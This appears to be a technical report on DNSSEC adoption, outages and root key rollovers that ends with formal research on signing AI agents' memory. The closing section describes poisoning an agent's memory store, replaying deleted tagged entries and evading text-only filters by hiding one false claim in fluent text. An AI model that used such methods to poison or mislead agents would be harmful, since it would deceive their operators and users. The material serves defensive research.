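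The system shows 15 to 20 million advertisements a day. Since they do not reach all countries evenly, APNIC weights each country's result by its number of internet users. The method is useful because it tests what a resolver does with a bad signature, which counts of signed domains or of requests for signatures cannot show. It does not measure how often those users visit signed domains, or test the connection between the resolver and the device. It also reaches only software that displays advertisements, so APNIC's figure doesn't cover an AI agent that runs in a data centre and uses whatever resolver its operator has configured there.

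### Why the query figures are so low

Radar's 0.54% does not measure how many resolvers check signatures. Cloudflare's resolver checks them by default, as Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues explained in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights* in 2025, and it withholds answers that fail unless the user's device has told it not to check. In September 2026, about 10.4% of the queries it received were for names in signed domains, and it would normally have validated all of those answers.

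Radar counts a query as end-to-end secure only if the domain is signed and the device either used an encrypted connection to the resolver or was "DNSSEC-aware", meaning that it asked for the signatures. The condition on the device matters because validation at the resolver does not protect the connection to the device. About five of the 1,000 queries (0.54%) qualified. Even that share may be too high, because a device that asks for signatures does not necessarily check them.

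TechnologyChecker reads Radar's figure for DNSSEC-aware clients as the share of resolvers that validate, and concludes that most resolvers ignore signatures. Its main example is Sweden, where 12.34% of queries in early 2026 were for signed domains but only 0.27% counted as secure end to end. But Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, reported in a March 2025 presentation, *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, that 85% of users in Sweden have validating resolvers. The protection most Swedish users of 1.1.1.1 lack is on the last step to their devices.

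The 0.54% is also hard to reconcile with Radar's other numbers. In September, 13.03% of queries arrived over the two main kinds of encrypted connection. If those users had looked up signed domains as often as others, encrypted queries alone would have brought the figure to about 1.35%. Either these users look up signed domains less often, or Cloudflare calculates the share differently from the description on its site. Cloudflare's technical documentation, copied in HexDocs' *Get DNS queries by cache status summary*, describes the measure as a breakdown of validated answers, which would mean a different denominator. The trend is probably more reliable than the level. The share rose from 0.41% in January 2026 to 0.62% in July, then fell to 0.54% in August and stayed there.

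In 2023, APNIC estimated that resolvers across the internet validated the answers to about 1% of queries, since just under 3% of queries were for signed names and some 30% of users had validating resolvers (3% × 30% ≈ 1%). The same calculation with the newest figures, 10.36% and 36%, gives 3.7%, but most of the increase comes from a change of source. APNIC and Radar both analyse queries to 1.1.1.1, yet in early 2025 Huston still put signed names at 3% of queries, while Radar's figure was above 7%. Neither explains the gap. Radar's figure also jumped from about 8% to 11.8% in August 2026 before falling back, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies some answers. The evidence therefore supports only a range of 1% to 4% for the share of queries whose answers are validated.

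### The 2017 studies

The most detailed study of how well people run DNSSEC is almost ten years old. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) used daily records from March 2015 to December 2016 for about 147 million domains under .com, .net and .org. Only about 1% of these domains published keys. Of those, 31% lacked at least one record that a resolver needs for validation, nearly always the DS record in the parent zone.

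A few hosting companies caused most of these gaps. The Swedish company Loopia ran more than 131,000 domains with published keys, but only one had a DS record, and that record was wrong. When the researchers asked the four worst companies for their reasons, an administrator at one replied that DNSSEC no longer had high priority for the company or its customers. But where owners or their providers finished the set-up, the DS record matched the domain's key in 99.9% of cases, and about 99.5% of the signatures the researchers checked were valid. Most of the invalid ones had expired.

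Key management was poor. Among signed domains, 39% had a key-signing key that fell short of NIST's recommendations, and more than 90% had a weak zone-signing key, usually 1,024-bit RSA. NIST had advised against keys of that length after 2013 because growing computing power made them easier to break. Anyone who breaks a key can sign forgeries that every resolver will accept. Replacing keys regularly limits the damage, but about 70% of domains kept the same key-signing key for all 21 months. One hosting company used a single key for more than 132,000 domains, so anyone who stole it could have forged records for all of them.

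In the other half of the study, the researchers tested resolvers by routing requests through 403,355 volunteers' computers in 177 countries. These computers used 59,513 resolvers, and 83% of them asked for signatures. The researchers then served names with missing, wrong or expired signatures to the 4,427 signature-requesting resolvers they could test often enough. Only 12% rejected the bad answers. Another 82% received the signatures but passed the bad answers on.

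The finding discredited earlier estimates that had inferred validation from requests for signatures, and the same objection applies to Radar's "DNSSEC-aware" clients. The finding measures resolvers, and a small company's resolver counts as much as a national provider's, so it can't be used to estimate how many users had protection. The researchers had to test Google's resolver, the largest public one, separately, and found that it validated. In surveys of users at about that time, roughly 26% had a validating resolver, although many of their devices fell back on one that didn't validate.

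Fewer than 1% of .com domains published keys at the end of 2016, but 4.3% were signed in 2023. Most of that growth came after the start of 2020, as the number of signed .com domains rose from 1.5 million to about 7 million. Validation reached 30% of users in 2023 and 36% in 2025. The rates of weak keys and missing records date from 2015 and 2016 and may no longer hold, but they show how a system can go wrong when each participant checks only its own part.

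### Registrars as the bottleneck

Most domain owners leave their DNS records to the registrar that sold them the domain. Only a registrar can pass a DS record to the registry, unless the registry has automated the process. For a companion study, *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017), Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues bought domains from 20 leading registrars and tried to set up DNSSEC as ordinary customers.

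Only three of the 20 could sign a domain that they hosted themselves. Prices and defaults at these three varied, and so did the results:

| Registrar | Offer in 2016 | Domains with DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| OVH | Free, if the customer chose it | 25.9% |
| NameCheap | On by default, but only with some plans | 0.59% |
| GoDaddy | 35 dollars a year | 0.02% |

Price may not explain the whole gap between OVH and GoDaddy, since their customers may differ in other ways. Still, very few people will pay extra for a protection whose effect they can't see.

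Owners who ran their own name servers had to give their DS record to the registrar. Eleven of the 20 registrars accepted one, but only two of those checked that it matched the domain's key. At the other nine, a copying error could have made the domain unreachable for users with validating resolvers. Three registrars took DS records by email, and two of them did not check that the message came from the customer, so an attacker could have forged an email to install his own key. At another registrar, a support agent who received the record by web chat installed it on someone else's domain.

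Set-up was harder still for customers of a separate DNS company such as Cloudflare. The DNS company creates the keys but has no access to the registry, so the customer has to copy the DS record from its website to the registrar's. About 40% of domain owners who started this never finished.

### Who pays and who benefits

An owner who signs a domain takes on work that never ends, because signatures expire and keys need replacing. The benefit depends on strangers, since signatures protect only visitors whose resolvers validate. A rough formula for the owner's yearly gain is

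gain ≈ v × (A − E) − C

where v is the share of visitors with validating resolvers and C is the cost of running DNSSEC. A is the loss that the owner would expect from forged answers without signatures, and E is the loss to expect from signing mistakes if every visitor's resolver validated. Both are multiplied by v because a resolver that ignores signatures neither blocks a forgery nor notices an expired signature.

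When v is small, the owner gets almost no benefit in return for C. Signing becomes more attractive as validation spreads only if A is larger than E. A large web shop loses money every minute that customers can't reach it, and web certificates already protect it against most impostors, so its E may well exceed its A. For such a shop, each additional validating resolver will cut off more customers after a mistake. This agrees with Huston's explanation that the most popular names remain unsigned because their operators fear a DNSSEC outage more than an attack on their DNS.

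A publisher who signs pages for AI agents would face the same calculation. If the publisher lets a signature expire, only the agents that check signatures will discard genuine pages.

Registrars have even less reason to act. To offer DNSSEC, they need software and trained support staff, and they answer the calls when something breaks, while the protection goes to their customers' visitors. An administrator at one registrar told Chung and colleagues that some customers believed DNSSEC caused trouble for visitors whose software did not support it. The registrar therefore left DNSSEC as an option for customers to select, on the same page as the paid extras.

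Resolver operators disagree about whether to validate. Comcast in the United States has validated for more than a decade and does so for 95% of its users. Huston found that by March 2025 providers in Mongolia, India, New Zealand and Iceland had recently switched validation on. Others had switched it off, including Altibox in Norway and Telkom in South Africa, where the rates had fallen to 4% and 7%. He says some providers see no clear case for validation.

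### What has raised adoption

Financial incentives increased DNSSEC adoption where registries offered them. The Swedish registry gave a discount of 10 kronor (about $1.10) a year for each correctly signed .se domain, according to APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017), and the Dutch registry had a similar scheme. At the end of 2016, 51.6% of .nl domains and 46.7% of .se domains published DNSSEC keys, compared with 0.7% of .com domains.

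Comparing domains within a single company avoids the differences between countries. Loopia in Sweden and KPN in the Netherlands published keys and signatures for their customers' domains under every ending, but Loopia submitted DS records only for .se domains, and KPN only for .nl domains. Both companies had the necessary software and staff, and completed this last step only where it earned a discount. The registries tested the domains every day and gave the discount only for those with correct keys, signatures and DS records.

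The Czech registry combined rebates with free training for registrars and help with their marketing. CircleID's *DNSSEC Update from ICANN 42 in Dakar* (2011) reported that 17% of .cz domains were signed after about two years of this campaign, when hardly any other registry had comparable numbers. Because the measures ran at the same time, it's impossible to say how much the rebates alone contributed.

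DNSSEC validation spread because a few large operators turned it on for their users, who did not have to understand it or ask for it. Comcast began validating for all its customers in 2012, and Google's public resolver followed in 2013. About 85% of users keep the resolver that their internet provider assigns, so a single configuration change at a provider can enable validation for millions of people. APNIC attributed about half of the 30% validation rate in 2023 to the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare.

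Automation addresses the step at which most domains failed in 2016. To change a key, an owner or DNS company publishes the new DS record in the domain's own zone, signed with the existing key. The registry finds this record, checks the signature and updates the parent zone, so nobody has to copy anything by hand. A newly signed domain has no trusted key yet, so for the first DS record the registry relies on a confirmation signed in the DNS company's own domain, which already has a complete chain of trust.

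In 2017, Chung and colleagues knew of almost no registry that supported such updates. By early 2026, the registries for .ch, .cz, .se, .za and several other national domains did. Generic domains such as .com need ICANN's approval first, and had not received it when Jantzen and Thomassen wrote. To prepare for that approval, engineers have agreed on common guidelines, published as RFC 10026. Under these guidelines, a registry should refuse any update that would break validation, and for the first few days it should let resolvers cache a new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes. An owner who discovers a mistake can then undo it quickly instead of waiting a day or longer for old data to expire. In the formula, automation reduces both C and E.

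The newest incentive comes from certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Before issuing a certificate, an authority looks up DNS records to confirm that the applicant controls the domain and that the owner permits this authority to issue certificates for it. Under rules updated for 2026, authorities must use DNSSEC to validate these lookups if the domain has it. Realtime Register's *DigiCert DNSSEC validation update start date postponed to 3 March 2026* gives one large authority's start date.

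The rule gives owners a new reason to sign their domains, because signing now protects against impostors who use forged DNS answers to obtain a certificate. This protection applies at every certificate authority that follows the rule, regardless of which resolvers the domain's visitors use. The rule also makes signing mistakes more serious, because an owner with a broken signature may be unable to renew a certificate. Realtime Register, which sells domains and certificates, responded by strongly recommending that customers verify that DNSSEC was not enabled on the domains they use for certificates, and that those who had enabled it review their configuration.

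### Is DNSSEC worth its cost?

The sceptical case in APNIC's 2023 article is that DNSSEC adds fragility in return for protection from "a rather obscure threat model". Owners of signed domains must coordinate key changes with the parent zone, and a small error can make a domain unreachable for a third of its visitors. A failure at a registry, like the one at Germany's .de, can cut off domains whose owners did nothing wrong. Signatures also make DNS replies larger, sometimes too large for one packet, which causes delays and retries. DNSSEC also usually leaves the last step to the user's device unprotected.

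Certificates considerably strengthen the sceptics' argument. If a forged DNS answer sends a bank's customer to an impostor's server, the impostor still needs a valid certificate for the bank's name, and without one the browser displays a warning. Huston finds it hard to identify what DNSSEC adds for a site that already has this protection. Companies with some of the best DNS engineers appear to agree, since they could easily sign their main domains and have chosen not to.

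Defenders reply that the sceptics are describing DNSSEC as it was when people ran it by hand. Jantzen and Thomassen compare it with web certificates, which were also slow to obtain and renew, and easy to get wrong, before Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, automated the process. They point out that the threats are real, including false DNS answers and attacks that divert internet traffic to the wrong network. Certificates also leave a gap, because the authorities that issue them rely on DNS to decide who controls a domain. An attacker who deceives the authority obtains a genuine certificate, so the browser shows no warning.

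In *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (CircleID, August 2026), Ramil Mastiyev reports checking 905 domains in twelve sectors. He found DNSSEC on 33.8% of government domains outside the United States, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. He infers that adoption depends less on technical skill than on whether somebody in the organisation is responsible for maintaining DNSSEC. He chose the sample himself, and he compares its well-known organisations with a 7% average across all domains, which is a poor match. But the ranking of the sectors fits the view that most owners don't lack engineering skill. Jantzen replied below the article that DNSSEC's bad reputation matters as well as its upkeep, and that she and Thomassen were working on both problems.

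The two sides are partly talking about different domain owners. For a small domain whose provider signs it and changes its keys automatically, DNSSEC requires almost nothing of the owner, and protection against fraudulent certificates is reason enough to sign. The provider can still make mistakes, but it is better placed than the owner to avoid them. For a company like Amazon, with a complicated DNS set-up and enormous losses from any outage, staying unsigned is defensible, at least until automation has a longer record on domains of that size. Neither side can say how many attacks validation has stopped, because users have nothing to report when a resolver discards a forged answer. Signing errors that take a large site offline are much easier to notice.

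## Incident reports on DNSSEC keys and validation

When signatures fail across a whole top-level domain, the registry and the operators of large resolvers usually publish accounts of what went wrong. The people who write these accounts have the logs and the code, so the accounts are good evidence of how a signing mistake turns into an outage. They are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because hardly anyone writes up a key change that went smoothly and failures at small domains mostly go unrecorded. An organisation describing its own mistake also chooses how much to reveal.

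Two top-level domains, .de and .al, failed within two months of each other in 2026. We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents because there is no count of successful rollovers across the more than 1,400 top-level domains. CircleID's *The Case for Longitudinal DNSSEC Data* proposes a long-running record of signed domains, which could reveal lasting misconfigurations and recurring rollover problems.

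### A routine rollover at .de

At about 19:30 UTC on 5 May 2026, during a routine replacement of the .de zone-signing key, Germany's .de registry, DENIC, began publishing signatures that resolvers could not verify. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) traces the failure to a program that DENIC had written itself, part of a new signing system that had gone into operation in April.

DENIC keeps its private keys in hardware security modules, devices that make signatures without releasing the key. The program should have generated one key pair and loaded it into all three modules, but it generated a separate pair for each and gave all three pairs the same identifying number. DENIC's software then published only one of the public keys. Only the module with the matching private key produced valid signatures, so about two thirds of the signatures on .de data were invalid.

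DENIC had tested the system and had outsiders audit it beforehand, but its test environment contained only one module. With one module, generating one key pair in total gives the same result as generating one per module, so the faulty program passed. Once the bad signatures were public, three monitoring tools detected them as intended, but DENIC did not process the alerts correctly and nobody intervened in time.

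The failure also affected domains that had never used DNSSEC, because the .de servers sign the proofs that such domains have no DS record. Most of these proofs now carried invalid signatures, so validating resolvers treated the answers as bogus. An unsigned web shop under .de became unreachable for customers with validating resolvers, but not for other customers.

A DNSSEC failure at a registry gives resolver operators a reason to leave validation off, since only validating resolvers lose the domains under it. Unsigned domains fail too, so the failure is no reason for domain owners to avoid signing.

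DENIC found no sign of an attack on its systems. But a resolver can detect only that a signature doesn't match, so it has to treat the registry's mistake like a forgery. Any system that fails closed does the same, and the damage depends on how much relies on the faulty key. In this case, all of .de relied on it, and the failure lasted about three hours.

As one remedy, DENIC plans to check part of the zone before publishing it. A full check is harder because DENIC changes the zone in small increments and never has a complete file of each version. An agent's operator has an easier task, because a program can verify each note against the public key right after signing it. This would catch a mismatched key before the agent relied on the note.

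### Stale answers and switched-off checks

During the .de outage, Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, had to reject the signatures, like every other validating resolver. In Cloudflare's account, *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) report that errors jumped at 19:30 and climbed for about three hours as cached records expired and the resolver requested new ones from DENIC. They caution that the error counts exaggerate the harm, since devices often repeat a failed query three or more times.

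Many users noticed nothing for a while because resolvers served stale answers. When a resolver can't get a good new answer, it may keep using the cached one after its time to live has run out. For this reason, the number of successful answers from 1.1.1.1 stayed fairly stable throughout the outage. This helps only with names somebody looked up before the failure, and it can send users to an address that the owner has since changed.

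An agent could also save the last version of a signed document that passed the check and use it when the current one fails. The operator would need to set a maximum age for the saved version. Otherwise, an attacker who can damage every new copy in transit could keep the agent using an old price list or a withdrawn policy indefinitely.

The stronger measure is a negative trust anchor, which tells a resolver to treat one zone as unsigned until further notice. RFC 7646 describes the procedure and gives mistakes at top-level domains as its main use. Cloudflare's resolver had no built-in support for this, so its engineers used an existing override rule that had the same effect. The rule was in place at 22:17 UTC, which ended the problem for users of 1.1.1.1 after two hours and 47 minutes. Neuteboom and colleagues write that resolver operators across the internet took this step within an hour,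 so by Cloudflare's own account it was slower than other operators.

While the override was in place, anyone able to forge a DNS answer could have sent users of 1.1.1.1 to a false address for any .de name. Neuteboom and colleagues accept this, but argue that returning errors had no security value once the failure was public and DENIC was fixing it. That claim goes too far, because the errors would still have stopped forgeries. Their better argument is that no user looking up a .de name that evening would have preferred an error to an unvalidated answer. This is surely true of somebody reading the news, but a certificate authority checking who controls a .de domain would have had good reason to prefer the error.

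The operator of a public resolver doesn't know what users will do with an answer, so it has to choose one rule for everyone. An agent's operator knows more about how the agent will use a page, so it can let the agent quote an unverified page in a summary but forbid it to make a payment based on one.

Cloudflare says it found the risk acceptable because the failure was widespread and publicly confirmed, and it affected all validating resolvers equally. An attacker who tampers with one resolver's traffic can cause the same errors there. If the operator responded to errors alone, the attacker could get validation switched off by causing enough errors.

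### The loss of signing at .al

Albania's communications authority, AKEP, runs the .al domain. On 3 July 2026 it tried to replace the domain's key. AKEP had to coordinate this with the DS record in the root zone, but it stopped serving the old key while that record still pointed to it. Cloudflare (2026) reconstructed the day from the outside:

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Effect on validating resolvers |
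|---|---|---|
| About 14:15 | AKEP published a new key and withdrew the old one | No key matched the DS record, so lookups failed |
| About 17:00 | AKEP withdrew the new key without restoring the old one | The zone had no keys at all, and lookups still failed |
| 17:15 | Cloudflare set a negative trust anchor | Lookups worked again for users of 1.1.1.1 |
| About 19:15 | AKEP had the DS record removed from the root | Lookups worked everywhere, without signatures |

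Cloudflare had first tried to contact AKEP but received no reply, partly because AKEP's contact addresses were under .al and therefore unreachable. Anyone who runs a signing system for agents could make the same mistake by publishing emergency instructions only as signed documents.

The outage lasted about five hours, but .al was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account in July, so even owners who had signed their own .al domains correctly had no working chain of trust. A failed rollover, rather than an attack, had removed the signatures.

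The .de and .al failures both began with a key change. Most signed domains in Chung and colleagues' 2017 study kept the same key-signing key throughout, which looked like neglect. A cautious owner who had read about the two failures might also keep the same key, though this increases the exposure if somebody steals it.

The Albanian case produced one improvement, the first use of a code that marks answers affected by a negative trust anchor. When such an anchor is active, the resolver leaves the AD bit unset, but it also does that for every unsigned domain. A program on the user's device therefore could not tell that the resolver had suspended a check it would normally make. Operators could announce the suspension on a status page, but that helps only people who check it. Babak Farrokhi of Quad9, another public resolver, proposed sending a code with each affected answer. Cloudflare joined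 the proposal and used the code, number 33, during the .al failure. Support in the Unbound resolver was under review in July.

A similar mark on every note an agent saves while its checks are off would let the operator find and recheck those notes later.

### Why the root key is harder to replace

The root zone has no parent to publish a hash of its key, so every validating resolver has to hold the root's key-signing key as its trust anchor. When that key is replaced, each resolver must have the new key before the root stops signing with the old one. ICANN, which manages the root key through its IANA functions, has replaced it twice.

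Most resolvers can add a new root key automatically, using the procedure in RFC 5011. The old key signs a set of keys that includes the new one. The resolver checks this set repeatedly and adds the new key to its trust anchors if it is still there after 30 days. Someone who had stolen the old key could introduce a key of their own this way, so the delay gives ICANN time to notice and respond before resolvers accept it.

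The procedure doesn't reach every resolver. Some operators turn automatic updates off, and some resolver programs lack permission to write the new key to disk. Other devices get their trust anchors only through software updates from the manufacturer. ICANN can't update any of these resolvers itself.

ICANN planned to replace the first root key, in use since 2010, in October 2017. Shortly before then, some resolvers had gained the ability to send the root servers queries listing the ID numbers of the root keys they trusted. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that these reports were few and confusing. Some resolvers reported trusting keys that had never existed in the root zone. Others reported the new key at one time and only the old key at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

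ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to study the reports and to contact software developers who had left the new key out of their programs and resolver operators who did not appear to be using it. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018 with a few disruptions, which Wessels and Arends say the organisations concerned could have prevented with better preparation. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) describes measurements in which the old signature disappeared from resolvers' caches over the next 48 hours. A resolver without the new key could therefore work normally on the day of the change and fail a day or two later.

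It's hard to say whether the postponement was necessary, because the reports that prompted it were unreliable and nobody knows how many resolvers would have failed in 2017. The delay did reveal software that lacked the new key, which ICANN could get fixed before the change. A year's wait seems reasonable for a key that every validating resolver depends on.

### Two contradictory measurements before October 2026

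ICANN meant to change the root key every three years after 2018. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies at which staff and outside witnesses use the key. ICANN generated a replacement in 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer no longer supported the hardware modules holding it. The next key, KSK-2024, appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the change for 11 October 2026, when KSK-2017 would have been signing for eight years.

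By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trust anchors to the root servers had the new key. Wessels and Arends found that adoption had followed almost the same curve as in the first rollover. The figure excludes resolvers that don't report, and it gives a resolver on one person's laptop the same weight as a national provider's. Only root server operators can collect the data.

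APNIC tried to count users instead, through the advertisements it uses to measure validation. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that a user's browser looks up two specially formed names for each key. The method works only with resolvers that support the test, which return a normal answer or an error depending on whether they trust the key.

| Resolver | Name that asks "is this key trusted?" | Name that asks "is this key not trusted?" |
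|---|---|---|
| Supports the test and trusts the key | Normal answer | Error |
| Supports the test and does not trust the key | Error | Normal answer |
| Does not support the test | Normal answer | Normal answer |

In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users with validating resolvers appeared to have resolvers that trusted the new key. On 20 April, APNIC added a second name to its test for the new key to make the results clearer. The share that appeared to trust the key then fell to 12%, while another 7% appeared to have resolvers that did not trust it. Results for the remaining users were unclear.

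Roughly 35% of users have validating resolvers, so if the 7% had been right and had stayed the same until October, the new key would have cut off about 2.5% of all internet users (0.07 × 0.35 ≈ 0.025). APNIC doubted its results and concluded, about how many resolvers were ready, "We just don't know." A device with several resolvers can produce a mixture of answers that fits no row of the table. Some users' resolvers also appeared to support the test for the old key but then failed to support it for the new one.

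The two figures measure different things, which explains some of the gap between 95% and under 20%. ICANN could not determine from either one how many people would lose service. APNIC had to assume that software makers had implemented the update procedure correctly, and most evidently had.

Revoked keys are no easier to observe. ICANN revoked the first root key in January 2019, but Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still held it in 2026. In March 2025, APNIC had put the share at about 0.5%, based on an earlier Verisign chart, and suggested that old copies of the key in operating system updates might be the cause. Neither source explains why the share would have risen. A resolver that still trusts a revoked key would accept data signed with it, so deleting the private key is a useful second precaution. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of KSK-2017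 for 29 April 2027, more than three months after its revocation.

A company that signs documents for other people's agents would start with less information than ICANN had. Agents run inside many organisations, and unless their software reports which keys they trust, the signer will learn of an outdated key only when somebody complains. The root operators got reports of trusted keys seven years after they began signing, and from only some resolvers. The problem hardly arises for notes that an agent both writes and reads, because one operator controls both copies of the key.

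### The change of 11 October 2026

The root began signing with the new key at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japan's .jp.

The known failures were scattered. By the morning of 13 October, nobody had reported a problem with the new key on the main mailing list where DNS operators discuss outages. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, cites one administrator whose DNSSEC-validating mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, had been unable to look up signed domains since the day of the change, and email had piled up. A router owner reported in a forum for ASUS products that the device's software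 contained only the old key.

*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) examined another ASUS model in more detail. Niiranen's router had the manufacturer's latest software, dated 31 August 2026, and trusted only the 2017 key. The day after the change, Reddit's main page loaded through the router, but lookups of Reddit's image servers returned errors. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found all of the names, and so did the router when Niiranen asked it to skip validation for the failing ones.

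While some records are still in the cache, some names can be expected to work and others to fail, which makes the cause hard to recognise. An owner who sees a page without pictures is unlikely to suspect a root key. Niiranen's router used dnsmasq, a program whose maintainer relies on software updates rather than the automatic procedure to deliver root keys. ASUS therefore had to supply the key, and had not done so for this model. An independent project that makes alternative software for ASUS routers had added it in February.

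Niiranen's article, which he wrote with the help of AI, reports one owner's test, and he found no reliable count of affected customers. Published code derived from ASUS's software leaves validation off by default, so many owners of similar routers may have been unaffected. His evidence still shows that 21 months' notice was not enough for a device on current software from a large manufacturer. It also shows that the quickest way for an owner to restore service is to switch validation off, and few will remember to switch it on again.

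Reports in the first days also miss some kinds of failure. If a user's device falls back on a second resolver that doesn't validate, the user loses protection but can still browse, and so sees no problem to report. Uninterrupted browsing after the change is therefore good evidence that ICANN avoided a large outage, but weaker evidence that every resolver that validated before still does.

### Replacing the algorithm as well

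The next change will be more complicated because ICANN also wants to replace the root's signature algorithm, RSA, with a newer one, ECDSA P-256. The new algorithm produces shorter signatures, and more signed zones now use it than use RSA. IANA plans to generate the next root key on 30 April 2027, and the RSA key should be retired in 2029.

The root will use both algorithms for about two years to give resolvers time to learn the new key. Including signatures from both makes replies larger, and DNS operators try to keep replies below 1,232 bytes so that each fits in a single packet. ICANN therefore intends to shorten the RSA zone-signing key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits during the transition. An RSA signature is as long as its key, so it will shrink from 256 to 192 bytes, which frees the 64 bytes that an ECDSA signature needs. According to an analysis by Verisign, the company that maintains the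 root zone with ICANN, 1% to 5% of replies would still exceed the limit.

ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) covers twelve responses to the plan, and the shorter key drew the most comment. Critics pointed out that it would lower the strength of the signatures from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each lost bit halves the work of breaking the key, so an attacker would need roughly 65,000 to 4 million times less computation. ICANN answered that each zone-signing key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short to break even the weaker key with current capabilities. Its security advisory committee agreed that the reduction was advisable, but asked for an independent estimate of what such an attack would cost.

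Several critics suggested moving the zone-signing key to ECDSA first, which would avoid the shorter RSA key. That order would break the existing rule that a zone must sign its data with every algorithm listed in its published keys. ICANN expects that the well-known resolver programs would handle this, but it refuses to rely on that for the root because older or rarely updated resolvers might fail in ways that are hard to diagnose.

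ICANN also plans to publish ECDSA signatures for a full quarter before it publishes the matching keys. If it published both together, a resolver might hold the new key alongside older cached records that have only RSA signatures, and a strict resolver could reject those records. The delay also gives ICANN a chance to withdraw the new signatures if some resolvers can't handle them.

The security committee asked why the two algorithms had to overlap for two years when the automatic procedure needs only 30 days, and suggested ending the overlap once enough resolvers reported the new key. ICANN declined because resolvers with manually configured keys may take months or years to be updated, and because the reports are too unstable to base such a decision on. After the 2018 change, the reports at first indicated that reliance on the old key had fallen, but queries then gradually increased again.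 ICANN agreed that it had not yet defined criteria for extending a phase, and promised to publish them.

The move to ECDSA will probably not be the root's last algorithm change. APNIC notes that the root's keys stay in use so long that ICANN may soon have to consider quantum-resistant algorithms. These have much larger keys and signatures, which would make it much harder to fit DNS responses into one packet. Documents and notes for agents don't have to fit into one packet, so designers can attach signatures under two algorithms at once if the format allows for it from the start.

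### KeyTrap and the cost of checking

A resolver can also fail because validation takes too much work. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner, 2024) describes such a flaw, called KeyTrap. A single reply from an attacker-controlled domain could keep a vulnerable resolver busy for up to 16 hours, leaving its users with little or no service. All the popular resolver programs had the flaw because they followed the DNSSEC standards correctly.

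Each signature identifies its key by a short number, and two keys in a zone can have the same number. The standards called for resolvers to try every key that might fit and every available signature before giving up. The number of checks could therefore reach the number of candidate keys times the number of signatures, so 10 of each could require 100 checks and 100 of each could require 10,000. The attacker needed no stolen key or valid signature, because a failed check takes as much computation as a successful one. The formal analysis by Zhang and colleagues excluded attacks of this type, so it would not have found the problem.

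The standards allowed resolvers to try many keys because this makes honest mistakes less harmful, but it also means hostile replies can take more computation to check. Although DENIC's three key pairs all had the same number, a resolver that tried each public key would have found the right one for every signature if DENIC had published all three. Resolver makers responded to KeyTrap in February 2024 by limiting how many checks a resolver will attempt, so a zone with unusual but honest data may now fail validation that it would once have passed.

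When an agent verifies documents from strangers, the strangers control how much it has to check. A page might come with hundreds of signatures, or a note with a history of thousands of entries. The software needs a limit on how many keys, signatures and earlier entries it will examine for one item. It has to treat anything beyond that limit as unverified, including long records from honest sources.

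## Formal results on signed agent memory

Signing an agent's own notes avoids most of DNSSEC's problems with keys, but the agent may still sign a false note. Two papers from June 2026 try to prove how much a defence can achieve despite this. One presents SMSR, which adds random sampling and a vote to signed memory. The other presents TMA-NM, which records where each note came from and limits what the agent may do based on that note.

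### A tag on every memory

In *SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), Sharma (2026) considers two kinds of attacker against an agent whose memory serves many users over many sessions. One is an outsider who can add entries to the database, for instance through a misconfigured cloud store, but doesn't have the operator's key. The other is an ordinary user who gets hostile entries saved by talking to the agent.

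Against the outsider, a trusted server program computes a MAC for every entry that the agent saves:

τᵢ = HMAC_K(contentᵢ ‖ session_idᵢ ‖ timestampᵢ)

K is the secret key, and the symbol ‖ joins the three pieces of data into one. When the agent looks something up, the program recomputes each tag and drops entries whose tag does not match. Someone who guesses a tag without K has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. Sharma calls the entries signed, although the tag is a MAC, not a digital signature.

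The tag covers an entry's text, session and time, but not the rest of the store, so an outsider with an old backup can still replay a deleted entry. Sharma's proof does not rule out such replays because it considers only newly forged tags. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested them on individually tagged user messages, and the software accepted the old message in all 76 trials. They propose adding a MAC over the complete, ordered list of messages, with the expected count. This also exposes missing messages, much as NSEC records let a resolver detect that somebody has hidden a name.

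### What a filter can learn from the text alone

Many defences inspect the wording of an entry and ignore its origin. Sharma's first theorem is that no deterministic filter of this kind can guarantee safety. Sharma assumes that for any question there is some fluent text whose vector is as close to the question's vector as the attacker likes. The attacker takes a long text of this kind and adds one false claim, which barely moves the vector. The result passes the filter because it is relevant and well written, and the false claim misleads the model.

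Sharma points out that the theorem doesn't apply to randomised methods or to methods that ignore content. The theorem also has a gap, because a deterministic filter can keep out every hostile entry by rejecting everything or by admitting only texts from a fixed list. The proof covers only filters that test for relevance and fluency. A theorem about all filters would have to require that they let genuine entries through.

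Fei and colleagues prove a result that takes genuine entries into account. Suppose that a system decides from text alone whether to act on a value in a record, such as an account number. Let p_L be the probability that it acts when the record is legitimate, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

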